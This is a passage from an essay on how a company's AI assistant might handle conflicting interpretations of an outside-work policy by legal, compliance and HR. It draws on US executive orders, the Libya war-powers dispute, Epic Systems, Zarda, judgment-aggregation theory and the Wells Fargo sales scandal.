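Letting legal and compliance overrule the business works best when the two agree. If both thought the course needed approval and sales called it harmless, the assistant could follow legal and compliance without working out whose interpretation was best. As with the other approaches, this would settle only what the policy means, not the facts or whether sales has the standing approval it claims.

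The engineer's question is harder because legal and compliance disagree. The company could rank the two departments, in which case the engineer would need approval only if compliance ranked above legal. But the arguments for letting legal and compliance overrule the business don't support either ranking. Neither department profits from the course, both have relevant expertise, and the health department warns in its guidance against putting compliance under legal. If the assistant used the strictest reading to break the tie, it would bring back the problems of that rule, including compliance's veto.

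The assistant can still follow the strictest reading temporarily while someone with authority settles the dispute. This makes sense when the cautious step requires little effort, the employee can take it alone, and the company can easily reverse it. Applying for approval normally meets these conditions. The assistant should present the strict reading to the engineer as a precaution, not as the correct reading of the policy.

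But if the course is on Saturday and compliance takes two weeks to process a form, waiting for approval has the same effect as refusing the course. The assistant should then give compliance the date and ask for a decision before Saturday.

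## Follow a common superior, and refer the dispute upward

Two departments of equal rank can't settle which has authority over the other. If legal says its reading of the outside-work policy prevails, compliance can say the same of its own, and neither has any reason to give way. Someone whose authority both already accept has to choose. On this view, an AI assistant that finds departments disagreeing should report this to a person or body above them, such as the general counsel, a policy committee or the chief executive.

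If the company's policy framework says where to refer such disputes, the assistant should refer them there. Otherwise the natural choice is the lowest-ranking person all the disputing departments report to. That person may be quite senior. For example, if HR reports to the chief operating officer and compliance to the chief executive, only the chief executive is above both.

A policy committee could do this work for the chief executive, but not if its members are the four department heads. In the outside-work example, their votes lead to opposite answers depending on what they vote on.

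### How US agencies refer legal disputes

The US executive branch has a written procedure for agencies that disagree about the law. *Executive Order 12146* (Office of the Federal Register, 1979) encourages agencies that can't resolve a legal dispute to submit it to the Attorney General. Agencies whose heads the president can dismiss at will must do this before going to court, unless a statute gives the decision to someone else. The Attorney General can also decide which agency has jurisdiction over a program.

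The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually does this work for the Attorney General. *Libya, "Hostilities," the Office of Legal Counsel* (Morrison, 2011) describes its customs. The office asks the affected agencies for their views and then gives its own best view of the law, which may differ from the best argument for what an agency wants to do. The executive branch treats the answer as binding unless the Attorney General or the president overrules it, and they almost never do. The 1979 order doesn't make these answers binding, and their authority comes largely from custom. A company setting up a similar procedure would lack that custom, so it should say in writing that the superior's ruling binds the departments.

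President Trump's Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), goes further by making the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees" of the executive branch, whether or not agencies disagree. Employees may not present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without the president's permission or the Attorney General's written permission. The order also covers independent agencies, which Congress had shielded from direct presidential control, but it exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

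The wording still lets officials argue against an opinion internally, and a company could sensibly copy that part. If compliance thought the chief executive's ruling was wrong, it would tell the chief executive so but still tell engineers to follow the ruling. The assistant would give employees the ruling and keep compliance's objection on file.

The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Asserting Greater Control Over Independent Agencies* (2025) that the order provides no process for the president or Attorney General to review agencies' interpretations in advance. In a company, an assistant would need a searchable list of rulings to know whether one existed. Without that list, it might mistake a chief executive's passing remark for a ruling.

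### Applying the 2025 order

The reach of the 2025 order is unclear, partly because one of its clauses bars it from impairing the authority that the law grants to agencies. Two days after the president signed the order, the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission said that this clause probably limits the order's effect, according to Jenner & Block's *Recent Executive Actions on Agency Independence*.

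The Democratic Party's national committees sued over the order's effect on the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. The FEC's *Democratic National Committee, et al. v. Donald J. Trump, et al* (2025) recounts their argument that the president could now tell the commission what position to take on any legal question. A president has an interest in how the commission treats the two parties. In June 2025 a federal judge dismissed the case because nothing showed that the order "has been or will be applied" to the commission, Law & Crime reported. The judge did not decide whether applying it would be lawful.

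The problem arose more directly after the Justice Department fired two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch. They appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which Congress created to judge such cases independently. The department argued that the board had to follow the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Merit Systems Protection Board's Authority to Adjudicate Constitutional Questions* (2025). That opinion required the board's judges to decide the constitutional arguments that agencies raise in defense of dismissals, but took no position on whether those arguments were correct.

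Bednar (2026), in *The Merit Systems Protection Board's Independence Is Dead*, objects that the board would then take legal direction from the chain of command whose decisions it reviews. Bednar writes that in the past the Office of Legal Counsel did not issue opinions binding independent agencies without their consent. In this opinion, the office told the board only which questions to answer. But if the board must follow the office on that, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also have to follow the office's answers.

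According to Bogardus's *Ruling eases Trump's push to fire feds* (2026), the board accepted the administration's argument in March 2026 that the Attorney General has constitutional authority to fire certain employees. The judges appealed, and several unions supported them in July in AFGE's *Corrected Brief of Amici Curiae Labor Organizations in Support of Petitioners* (2026).

A company should therefore distinguish departments that disagree from bodies it has set up to review its own decisions. The chief executive can settle an argument between legal and compliance about a policy, but a panel that hears employees' appeals against dismissal shouldn't have to accept the reading of the policy held by whoever dismissed them.

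### Whether bombing Libya was "hostilities"

In 2011 President Obama had to choose between two readings of the word "hostilities." The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to withdraw US forces from hostilities unless Congress authorizes them to stay. Obama had ordered air strikes on Libya in March, and the 60 days ran out on May 20 without authorization. NATO had taken over the operation by then, but US forces were still taking part. Morrison cites reports of about 60 strikes by American warplanes and 30 by drones after the handover.

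Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's general counsel, thought this amounted to hostilities, and Attorney General Eric Holder agreed. Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, thought it did not. The president sided with Bauer and Koh, and the strikes continued.

In *Libya and War Powers*, Koh (2011) defended this reading before a Senate committee. The Resolution doesn't define "hostilities", and Koh argued that Congress had deliberately left the term vague. In 1975 government lawyers had told Congress that "hostilities" meant US units exchanging fire with opposing forces. In Libya, US forces played a supporting role, with no troops on the ground and no casualties, and were not exchanging fire with the enemy. Koh conceded that "reasonable minds can disagree".

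Many critics objected to the process as well as the reading. Normally the Office of Legal Counsel would have gathered the agencies' views and written an opinion, which the president could then have overruled. This time, according to press reports, the agencies' lawyers sent their views to Bauer, who passed them to the president. Bauer had himself taken a side in the dispute. Goldsmith, who had led the Office of Legal Counsel, argued in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (2011) that a president who is the first to decide such a question will inevitably lean toward the reading that saves his policy.

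Others accused Obama of shopping for an answer. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, said he had "trolled for attorneys" who would let him do what he wanted. The order of events gives the charge some support. In *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the "Best View"*, Goldsmith (2018) recounts that as the deadline approached, Johnson, Krass and the National Security Council's top lawyer all appeared to think the air strikes could not lawfully continue. Bauer and Koh developed their theory just before the president decided. But a president would normally hear advice from the people in both their posts, and Morrison cautioned that press accounts based on leaks might be incomplete.

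The president's defenders saw nothing wrong with his choosing among his lawyers' views. Posner and Vermeule argued in *Libyan Legal Limbo* that the Constitution makes the president responsible for executing the laws, so his subordinates' legal views should not bind him, even presumptively. Outside the Beltway's *Obama Overruled Lawyers on Libya* quotes a White House spokesman describing "a full airing of views".

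Bauer (2018) later defended such advice more fully in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis*. Lawyers often disagree about which reading is best, and what looks like a legal disagreement may be about policy. Bauer argues that in a national security crisis, a president may rely on any reasonable reading made in good faith, provided the administration discloses how it reached its position and why.

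Morrison and Goldsmith agree that the president had the authority to decide. They differ from Posner and Vermeule on how much weight he should give to the office that normally answers such questions. Morrison argues for great weight on practical grounds. If presidents often overrule the office, its lawyers will start telling them what they want to hear, and its approval will no longer reassure anyone. The same could happen to a compliance department whose chief executive regularly overrules it. Bauer's argument has less force in a company, where few policy questions are crises.

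A chief executive also has less need than Obama did to stretch the meaning of a word. Obama could not amend the War Powers Resolution, so without Congress he could continue the strikes only under a reading that allowed them. A chief executive who wants the engineer to teach can usually grant an exemption or have the policy changed. The assistant should ask which of these the chief executive intends, because an exemption covers one engineer, while a ruling that honoraria aren't pay covers everyone.

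AI assistants could make it much easier for employees to shop among departments for the answer they want. A sales manager who gets a "no" from compliance can have the assistant ask HR a minute later, then reword the question for legal. To prevent this, the assistant should include every reading it has received when it refers the dispute upward. It should also follow the company's usual route for such disputes, even if the manager suggests a friendlier executive.

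### Agreeing on a joint reading

The departments may be able to settle the dispute themselves by jointly issuing one reading. Under the 1979 order, disputes likewise go to the Attorney General only when agencies can't resolve them.

Weaver (2014), in *Multiple-Agency Delegations & One-Agency Chevron*, argued that courts should be especially deferential to rules that Congress tells several agencies to write together, such as the Volcker Rule, which was created after the financial crisis to restrict banks from trading on their own account. In such cases, Congress has clearly chosen a group of agencies to interpret the statute together. *Loper Bright* has since ended the kind of deference Weaver wanted to extend, but the reasoning also applies within a company. A reading that legal, compliance and HR all accept draws on more knowledge than any one department's, and none of them can later tell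 employees to ignore it.

Agreement can take years, though. Congress ordered the Volcker Rule in 2010, and the agencies issued the final version in December 2013. An engineer with a course this weekend needs a much earlier deadline, after which the dispute goes to a superior.

Weaver also leaves open what should happen if two agencies later read their joint rule differently. A company can reduce this risk by making the departments agree on reasons as well as a result. Suppose compliance gives in and all three departments announce that the engineer needs no approval. If legal still thinks the conflict is too remote and HR still thinks an honorarium isn't pay, they will disagree again when an engineer accepts an honorarium from a competitor.

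A compromise may also change the policy instead of interpreting it. For example, the departments might agree that only fees above $500 require approval, though the policy contains no such figure. Whoever approves changes to the policy would need to approve that amendment.

### What to put in a referral

If the departments can't agree, the assistant can save the superior a good deal of work by setting out the dispute clearly. Morrison's account of good practice in government is a useful guide. The deciding office should hear from every affected agency, early enough for its answer to be of use, and should put its conclusion in writing where possible. For the outside-work example, and supposing that the chief operating officer is the right superior, a referral might read:

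> To the Chief Operating Officer, with copies to legal, compliance, HR and sales: Our policy requires approval for "outside paid work that could conflict with the company's interests". A distributor has offered a field engineer an honorarium to teach a weekend course to its staff. Does the engineer need approval? Compliance says yes, because it considers the course paid work and thinks it could conflict with our interests. Legal agrees that the course is paid work but sees no conflict. HR thinks a conflict is possible but does not count an honorarium as paid work. Each department's own statement is attached, with its author and date. Please decide whether "paid work" includes an honorarium and how likely a conflict must be to count as one that "could" occur. Your answer will also apply to six other engineers with similar invitations. Sales says its engineers have standing approval. The assistant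 is looking for the record of that approval, and you do not need to decide that point. The course is on Saturday, so please reply by noon on Thursday. Until then, the assistant is advising the engineers to apply for approval.

The referral quotes the policy because a paraphrase can favor one side. Paraphrasing it as "outside work for pay", for instance, would make HR's reading look weaker than it is. The departments' statements are attached so that the superior doesn't have to rely on secondhand accounts of their readings, and each department gets a copy so it can correct the assistant's summary. The departments' reasons matter because a superior who saw only that three departments opposed one would miss how much the three disagree among themselves.

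The assistant could add its own view of the best reading, clearly labeled, but it may be better to leave it out unless the superior asks. If the assistant volunteered its view, it would be taking a side while collecting the arguments, as Bauer did.

### What to do while waiting

Applying for approval is usually the easiest precaution, but sometimes an employee has to choose between acting on an uncertain reading and waiting for a ruling. Let p be the chance that the reading is right, L the loss if it is wrong and W the cost of waiting. Acting is the better choice only if

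(1 − p) × L < W.

Suppose legal's reading, which lets the engineer teach without approval, is 60% likely to be right, and postponing the course until the superior rules would cost $200. Whether to postpone depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

| Loss if the reading is wrong | Expected loss from acting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 40% of $10,000 = $4,000 | $200 | Wait |
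| $300 | 40% of $300 = $120 | $200 | Act |

With these odds, the two choices are equally good when a mistake costs $500. If it costs $10,000, the engineer should wait unless legal's reading is more than 98% likely to be right.

The calculation assumes that the superior always gets the answer right. If the superior is wrong 10% of the time and those mistakes cost just as much, waiting has a total expected cost of $1,200 in the $10,000 case, which is still well below $4,000. In the $300 case it rises to $230, so acting remains better.

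Long delays can change the answer. If waiting costs $200 a day, waiting more than 20 days for a ruling costs more than the $4,000 expected loss from acting. An assistant that has already waited two weeks should consider only how much longer the ruling will take, since it can't recover the cost of those two weeks.

The 60% is the weakest figure. An assistant could estimate it by checking how often superiors have upheld similar readings, but shouldn't do so by counting departments. It also shouldn't use this calculation to justify breaking the law or putting someone in danger.

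### A superior who is slow, overloaded or involved

Referral works only if the superior answers. Bednar reports that from January 2017 to March 2022 the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide appeals, and about 3,800 cases piled up. A company should name a deputy and specify what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. That default also affects which department will press for a ruling, since sales will want one quickly if engineers must apply for approval in the meantime, and compliance will if they may go ahead without it.

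The assistant can prevent some delays by looking for conflicts before an employee is waiting for an answer. Morrison suggests that the Office of Legal Counsel should ideally have studied the "hostilities" question from the start of the Libya operation, because 60 days pass quickly. Likewise, an assistant that finds a conflict between legal's memo and HR's honoraria page could refer the question upward before any distributor issues an invitation.

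Overload is harder to avoid in a large company. If one in a thousand of the 2.1 million conversations that IBM's assistant handles each year revealed a disagreement between departments, a superior would receive about 2,100 referrals, or roughly eight every working day. The assistant should combine referrals that raise the same question and reuse published rulings. It also needn't refer a question when all the departments' readings lead to the same action. The Office of Legal Counsel is selective too. In Morrison's view, it should ordinarily take questions on which it has built expertise, significant questions of executive power, and those likely to cause public controversy. A company could reserve referrals for questions that recur or where a mistake would be expensive.

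A superior with a stake in the result is a more serious problem, because rank doesn't make anyone impartial. If the chief operating officer's bonus depends on the distributor's orders, the assistant should say so in the referral and send it to an executive without that interest, or to a board committee if there is no such executive. If no disinterested superior is available, the company can at least get a written reading from someone outside the dispute before the superior decides. Morrison recommends that a president who prefers another agency's view to the Office of Legal Counsel's should first have the preferred view put in writing. A chief executive who had to explain in writing why an honorarium isn't pay might grant an exemption instead.

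The assistant should ask someone who supervises both legal and compliance what "could conflict" means. Companies often think first of the general counsel, since the Attorney General settles such disputes in government, but the general counsel runs the legal department, which has already taken a position on the engineer's course. The 1979 order has a similar weakness, because it makes no exception for disputes in which the Justice Department is one of the agencies. The general counsel can still decide whether the approval requirement is lawful.

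## Treat no department's reading as binding when they disagree

A superior may take days to rule on a dispute, and in some companies nobody has the authority to rule on it. Some would say the AI assistant should then interpret the policy itself instead of looking for a department to follow.

The argument is that an engineer normally accepts compliance's reading of the outside-work policy because compliance is giving the company's position. When legal and HR tell the engineer the opposite, the company has no single position to accept. On this view, no reading is then binding, and the assistant should give each only the weight its reasons deserve.

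This approach has some appeal because no department can win through rank or by being the most cautious. A department with a good point about a single word also gets credit for it, even if the rest of its reading is poor.

### A government of two minds

The best-known statement of the idea comes from a dispute about employment contracts. In April 2014 Epic Systems, a health care software company, emailed its employees an agreement that required them to bring wage claims individually, before a private arbitrator. Continuing to work there counted as acceptance. Jacob Lewis, a technical writer, agreed but later sued in federal court for unpaid overtime.

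Two statutes seemed to conflict. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements, while the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together. The National Labor Relations Board, an independent agency that administers the 1935 Act, had decided that the Act barred agreements like Epic's. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2017) took the employers' side in Lewis's case and in two others that the Supreme Court heard with it, including one in which the Board was a party.

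The employees asked the Court to defer to the Board, but the justices refused and ruled five to four for the employers (Certpool, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Jacob Lewis*). *An Epic Change to Employment Law* (Brady, 2021) gives their three reasons. First, the Board had read its own statute in a way that limited the Arbitration Act, which it doesn't administer. Second, the ordinary tools of interpretation resolved the question, so no ambiguity remained. Third, the executive branch disagreed with itself. One argument for deference is that officials who answer to voters should make policy choices, but the executive seemed "of two minds", in a passage that the law firm Ogletree quotes, so it had no single position to answer for.

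Either of the other reasons would probably have been enough, so *Epic Systems* supports the view less strongly than that passage suggests. Ogletree's lawyers wrote only that the Court "appeared to hold" that deference ends when two agencies formally disagree about a statute. The point about the second statute is also useful to a company. If HR interprets one of its own policies in a way that narrows compliance's outside-work policy, HR's knowledge of its own policy is no reason to accept its reading of compliance's.

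In 2010, a skydiving company fired Donald Zarda, an instructor. Zarda said he was fired for telling a client he was gay, and sued under a 1964 law against job discrimination "because of" sex. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law in workplaces, concluded in 2015 that it covers sexual orientation. When the Second Circuit heard the case, *Zarda v. Altitude Express* (2018), the Justice Department told the court that the law does not.

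Lawyers for the EEOC and the Justice Department both appeared before thirteen judges. Judge Rosemary Pooler called this "a little awkward", according to BuzzFeed News' *With Trump In Charge, Federal Lawyers Are Now Fighting Each Other*. The court had invited the EEOC's brief but not the Justice Department's, the National Law Review reported. The judges asked why the department had joined the case late and whether it had consulted its own civil rights division, according to CBS News' *Civil Rights Act Must Cover Sexual Orientation As Well; Attorney Says*. An assistant could usefully ask similar questions when a department offers a reading in the middle of a dispute.

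In his written opinion, Chief Judge Katzmann called the Justice Department "the government" because it litigates for the United States, while the EEOC's lawyers represent only the EEOC. The department gained no advantage from that title. Katzmann relied on the statute's text and on precedent, and answered the department's arguments one at a time. For example, he tested for sex discrimination by comparing a woman attracted to women with a man attracted to women, while the department wanted to compare her with a man attracted to men. Katzmann replied that the department's comparison would show only whether an employer treats gay men and lesbians alike, when the question was whether sexual orientation depends on sex. The court ruled ten to three for Zarda's side, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2020.

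The law firm Goodwin pointed out at the time that courts had not settled how to treat conflicting readings from different agencies in the same case. *Zarda* shows that judges can decide such a case without settling that question if they interpret the law themselves.

### Shared statutes and the reply from *Martin*

The D.C. Circuit had earlier declined to defer to agencies on statutes that several of them interpret, and it applied this approach in *CF Industries v. FERC*. In 1977 Congress moved authority over the "transportation of oil by pipeline" from the Interstate Commerce Commission to the new Department of Energy, where the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) exercised it. For 12 years FERC also regulated the rates for piping anhydrous ammonia, a fertilizer. FERC then decided that ammonia wasn't oil and that the older commission was responsible for it. It explained that it had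 never examined the question and had relied on the older commission's view. The older commission changed its mind and agreed.

CF Industries, which shipped ammonia and apparently thought FERC was the tougher regulator, challenged the decision. Silberman (1991), writing for the court, read the statute without deferring to FERC. Congress evidently meant "oil" to include gasoline and diesel, but nothing in the text suggested that it included a fertilizer with no bearing on the energy supply. Silberman added in a footnote that the agencies' agreement might have been a compelling reason to defer if the court had needed to, but that if they had disagreed, it would "clearly be impossible to defer".

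As Silberman notes in his footnote, nobody can follow two opposite readings, but a court can follow one if it has a reason to choose it. In *Martin*, the Secretary of Labor and the Commission disagreed just as openly, and the Supreme Court asked which of them had the authority to interpret the regulation.

These decisions are consistent if disagreement matters only when neither body has authority over the question. The Board in *Epic Systems* administered one of the two statutes, and the agencies in *CF Industries* shared a single statute, although the D.C. Circuit was later more favorable to agencies with exclusive domains. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have interpreted statutes for themselves even when the agencies agree, so these decisions matter to a company mainly for their reasoning.

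Brady's objection to *Epic Systems* is another reason to limit the view this way. Brady argues that under that decision, the executive could end courts' deference to an independent agency's reading just by filing a brief opposing it, even though the law protects the agency from presidential control. Similarly, a chief executive who didn't want to overrule compliance openly could ask HR for a contrary memo, and compliance's reading would stop binding the assistant.

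Departments could also exploit this rule. Any department that expected the assistant to agree with it would have a reason to object, and it could check first by asking the assistant how it reads the policy. So if the company has given compliance the authority to interpret the outside-work policy, the assistant should still follow compliance's reading when HR objects. The case for independent judgment is much stronger when the company hasn't given anyone that authority.

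### The assistant's own reading

Suppose the engineer's company is like that. The assistant would start with the phrase "paid work". Compliance and legal have the better argument here. HR can say that an honorarium is a customary thank-you, not an agreed price, but the engineer receives it for teaching, and money from a distributor can sway an employee whatever the distributor calls it.

"Could conflict" is harder to interpret. Legal can argue that if every remote possibility counted, almost any outside job could conflict with the company's interests and the phrase would exclude nothing. Compliance can reply that approval exists so that somebody can check for conflicts, so the threshold for asking should be lower than the threshold for refusing. Both arguments are good, so an honest assistant would be unsure about this phrase, though fairly confident about the other, and therefore unsure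 whether the engineer must ask.

### Counting the departments' votes

An assistant in that position might prefer to count how many departments support each reading. The sales unit would be left out, because it claims an exemption and takes no position on the wording. The other three read the policy as follows.

| Department | Is the course paid work? | Could it conflict? | Does the engineer need approval? |
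|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal | Yes | No | No |
| HR | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The majority answers to the first two questions together mean that the engineer must ask, yet two of the three departments conclude that the engineer needn't. None of the three has reasoned badly. Each majority is a different pair of departments, and only compliance answered yes to both questions.

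Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, call this the doctrinal paradox, a name from their earlier work on courts. In their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Liability requires both a valid contract and a breach. If the judges' views follow the pattern in the table, the defendant loses when the court votes on each issue and wins when it votes on the result.

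List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme case. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these points, so every point has a two-to-one majority. Voting on each point separately would commit them to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

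Judges in real courts can also agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons. Ten judges in *Zarda* agreed on the result. Eight joined the part of Katzmann's opinion about discrimination based on whom an employee associates with, seven joined the part on the words "because of" sex, six joined the part on stereotypes, and five joined the part that compared men with women. Zarda's side needed only the result, but an assistant also has to answer the next employee's question, and that answer depends on which reasons the company accepts.

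In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) argue that neither way of counting is always better. They suggest that judges facing the paradox discuss which method suits the case and then vote on the method. That might work for departments that agreed on a method before any dispute. But once the engineer has asked, legal and HR have a reason to prefer counting conclusions, and they would outvote compliance.

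A more basic weakness of voting is that it cannot settle what a policy means. Kornhauser and Sager distinguish preferences from judgments. When friends vote on where to eat, each is the authority on what they want, so it is fair to count their choices and ignore their reasons. A judgment is a claim that can be wrong. Whether an honorarium is "paid work" under this policy is a judgment, so two votes for "yes" are at best evidence that the answer is yes.

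### Why a different voting rule wouldn't help

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. They consider any rule that combines the members' judgments on connected claims into a single set of judgments for the group, and they set three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule must work for every combination of judgments that rational members might hold.
- **Anonymity.** It must not matter which member holds which judgment.
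- **Systematicity.** The rule must treat every claim alike, so that the group's verdict on a claim depends only on which members accept it.

The group's judgments must also be rational, meaning that for every claim it considers, the group accepts either the claim or its negation, but not both, and that it accepts whatever follows logically from the claims it has accepted. List and Pettit show that no rule can meet all these requirements when a group of two or more members must judge two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim.

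The engineer's case shows why this is so for three departments. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of departments that accept a claim can matter. Two accept "the course is paid work", two accept "the course could conflict", and two accept "it is not both". The rule must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group must accept that the course is both, and therefore that it is paid work, which it has also rejected. The argument applies to any threshold, so requiring a unanimous vote wouldn't help.

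A group can avoid the paradox only by giving something up. If it gives up anonymity, it can let one member decide, perhaps only when the paradox arises and with a right of appeal. List and Pettit observe that many corporate bodies implicitly give their directors this role. A company can do the same for disputes between departments by naming a policy owner or a superior to decide.

If the group drops systematicity, it can vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow from them. The engineer would then have to ask for approval. But the members must first agree on which claims take priority, and legal and HR would have to accept an order under which they lose. The group could also drop the requirement that its judgments be complete and leave some questions open.

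The remaining way to avoid the paradox is to bring the departments' views closer together, so that the combinations that cause it don't arise. In the engineer's case, the paradox would disappear if any one of the three departments changed its answer to either question. The engineer would need approval if legal decided there was a possible conflict or HR decided that an honorarium was pay, but not after any of the other four changes. So the assistant should show each department the others' reasons before it counts their answers.

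Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, insists on separating two easily confused problems. In the first, two ways of counting give different results, and in the second, the group's majority judgments contradict each other. An assistant that only had to answer the engineer could avoid both by picking one method. But if it published each majority view as guidance, employees would read that honoraria are pay, that teaching distributors could conflict with the company's interests, and that such courses need no approval.

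Replacing the departments with a panel of AI models that read the policy and vote could lead to the same paradox, and the votes may carry less information than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven model families on whether one statement follows from another, and found that their nine votes were worth only about two independent ones. Deciding whether "teaching for an honorarium" counts as "paid work" is a similar task, so a seven-to-two vote among models would be weak evidence for the majority's reading.

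### One more claimant

The main objection to independent judgment is that it makes the assistant another competitor for authority. Four departments already disagreed about the engineer's course. The assistant adds one more reading, and no employee can question the assistant at a board meeting or hold it responsible for a mistake.

Courts avoid this objection because the law gives judges the power to decide cases and lets a higher court or the legislature correct them. A company that installs an assistant to answer questions has not given it that power. The assistant's reading could also change when the developer releases a new version of the model, without anyone at the company deciding anything.

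*Epic Systems* argues that conflicting readings are a problem because nobody can say who is accountable for the company's position. If that is right, letting an assistant that is accountable to nobody settle the question makes the problem worse.

Defenders of independent judgment can reply that the assistant doesn't have to rule on anything. It can offer a provisional reading, disclose the dispute and leave the decision to people, while it refers the question upward. Its answer to the engineer might be:

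> Compliance says you need approval for this course. Legal and HR say you don't, but they disagree about why. Nobody has settled the question yet, and I have referred it to the Chief Operating Officer. I think an honorarium is pay and that whether the course "could conflict" is a close call, but my reading doesn't bind anyone. If you apply for approval now and get it, you can teach the course whatever the ruling is.

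This reply is mostly good. The engineer learns more than any one department would have explained, and every department can still try to persuade the Chief Operating Officer. But an employee might treat "my own reading" as official because it comes from the company's own system. The assistant can reduce that risk by leaving its reading out when the advice would be the same without it. Here, applying is sensible under any of the readings, so the assistant could cut the sentence that gives its own.

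### When the assistant has to act

Disclosing a dispute works when an employee has asked a question and can decide what to do, but not when the assistant itself has to act. Suppose the engineer wants to borrow company equipment for the course, and the assistant may release it only to employees who have any required approval. Releasing it would follow the conclusion that legal and HR share, and refusing would follow compliance's. Waiting until Monday would amount to refusing, because the course is on Saturday.

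The assistant should first look for a step that doesn't commit the company to either reading, such as reserving the equipment while asking for a quick decision. If no such step is left by Friday evening and the company has set a default for unresolved disputes, the assistant should apply that default.

Without a default, the assistant should generally act on the reading of the department with the best claim to authority, even if it would have read the policy differently. Here that is compliance, which owns the policy. Ownership may not prove that compliance can interpret the policy, but it gives compliance a better claim than the assistant has. Somebody in compliance can also explain the decision to the engineer and correct it before the next course. The assistant should still use its own judgment to refuse to act on a reading that no careful person could accept, such as one that treats unpaid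 football coaching as paid work.

Sometimes no department has a better claim than the others, so the assistant can only act on its own reading. It should record what it did and why, and send the record to a person who can reverse it. The company should name that person before it lets the assistant act at all.

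## What company failures show about divided authority

Some of the approaches described so far assume that a company makes fewer mistakes when several departments have a say, because each may notice what the others miss. Others assume that sharing responsibility among departments leaves no one accountable, a worry the Supreme Court had in *Martin*.

Company failures offer some evidence about divided authority. Two US cases left unusually detailed records: the sales scandal at Wells Fargo, a large bank, and the proceeding against Theodore Urban, the top lawyer at a brokerage that employed a dishonest broker.

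### The sales scandal at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, set steep sales goals for its branches. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, the pressure led thousands of employees to open as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had not authorized, and the bank agreed in 2016 to pay $185 million to settle the investigations. The bank's independent directors hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the findings by department.

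The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. Nobody there disputed that opening an account without the customer's consent was misconduct, but the departments failed to settle what so many dismissals meant or who was responsible for finding out.

| Department | Its part in handling sales misconduct | How it saw the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Community Bank | Set the sales goals and bonuses, with its own risk and HR staff | Bad employees and weak local managers |
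| Corporate risk | Oversaw risk across the whole bank | Until late 2013, a small and well-managed problem |
| Law | Advised on dismissals and handled the lawsuits that followed | Employees cheating the bonus scheme, at a modest cost in litigation |
| HR | Dealt with hiring, training, discipline and pay | Separate cases, which nobody added up |
| Internal investigations | Investigated allegations and recommended dismissals | In 2004, a result of the sales goals; later, a rising number of cases |
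| Audit | Tested whether controls worked | Controls were effective, because they caught offenders |

Several departments thought the problem was someone else's responsibility. The chief operational risk officer left sales practices to the business units and to law, HR, audit and investigations. The auditors thought the business should find the causes. In July 2012 Michael Bacon, who oversaw internal investigations, emailed senior auditors about a "spike" in serious cases. One of them assumed that Bacon was following it up. A 2014 framework made a group in corporate risk responsible for overseeing sales practices, but nobody there took charge of the subject until 2015.

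This is good evidence that divided authority can leave nobody responsible. But the same record shows that several departments noticed the problem early. In August 2004 a manager in internal investigations reported that employees felt they couldn't meet their goals without cheating. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager recommended that the company reduce or drop the goals and stop threatening to dismiss employees who missed them. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and HR staff in the Community Bank, among others, and the directors found no evidence that it went any higher.

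By about 2011 the bank's employment lawyers had also recognized sales pressure as a root cause. In 2012 a team from HR, law, compliance and investigations advised the Community Bank's leaders to stop raising sales goals. The leaders lowered them slightly for 2013. The bank abolished product sales goals in October 2016, twelve years after the investigators suggested it.

None of the departments that raised the alarm could change the goals. The bank's managers liked to tell each other to "run it like you own it", and the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could not give the business units orders. When a regional manager discussed the goals with Loughlin in 2012, Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, told the manager to stop.

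The case can therefore be read in two ways: too many departments shared the problem, or one unit had the final say over its own conduct while the others only advised it. On the second reading, the case is a warning against always following the department that writes and enforces a rule. The Community Bank set the goals, disciplined employees who cheated to meet them, and controlled much of what the rest of the bank knew about the results.

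### A shared label and a missing number

The departments also all called the misconduct "gaming", which the investigators had defined as manipulating or misrepresenting sales to earn pay or meet goals. The term was misleading because it makes the bank sound like the victim. In 2002, almost an entire branch in Colorado took part in gaming. Most people at the bank remembered tellers claiming credit for referrals they hadn't made, but employees at the branch had also issued debit cards without customers' consent. Patricia Callahan, later the bank's chief administrative officer, remembered the incident as having no effect on customers and viewed later reports the same way. But from 2008 to early 2016, missing customer consent was the largest category of allegations, at 39%.

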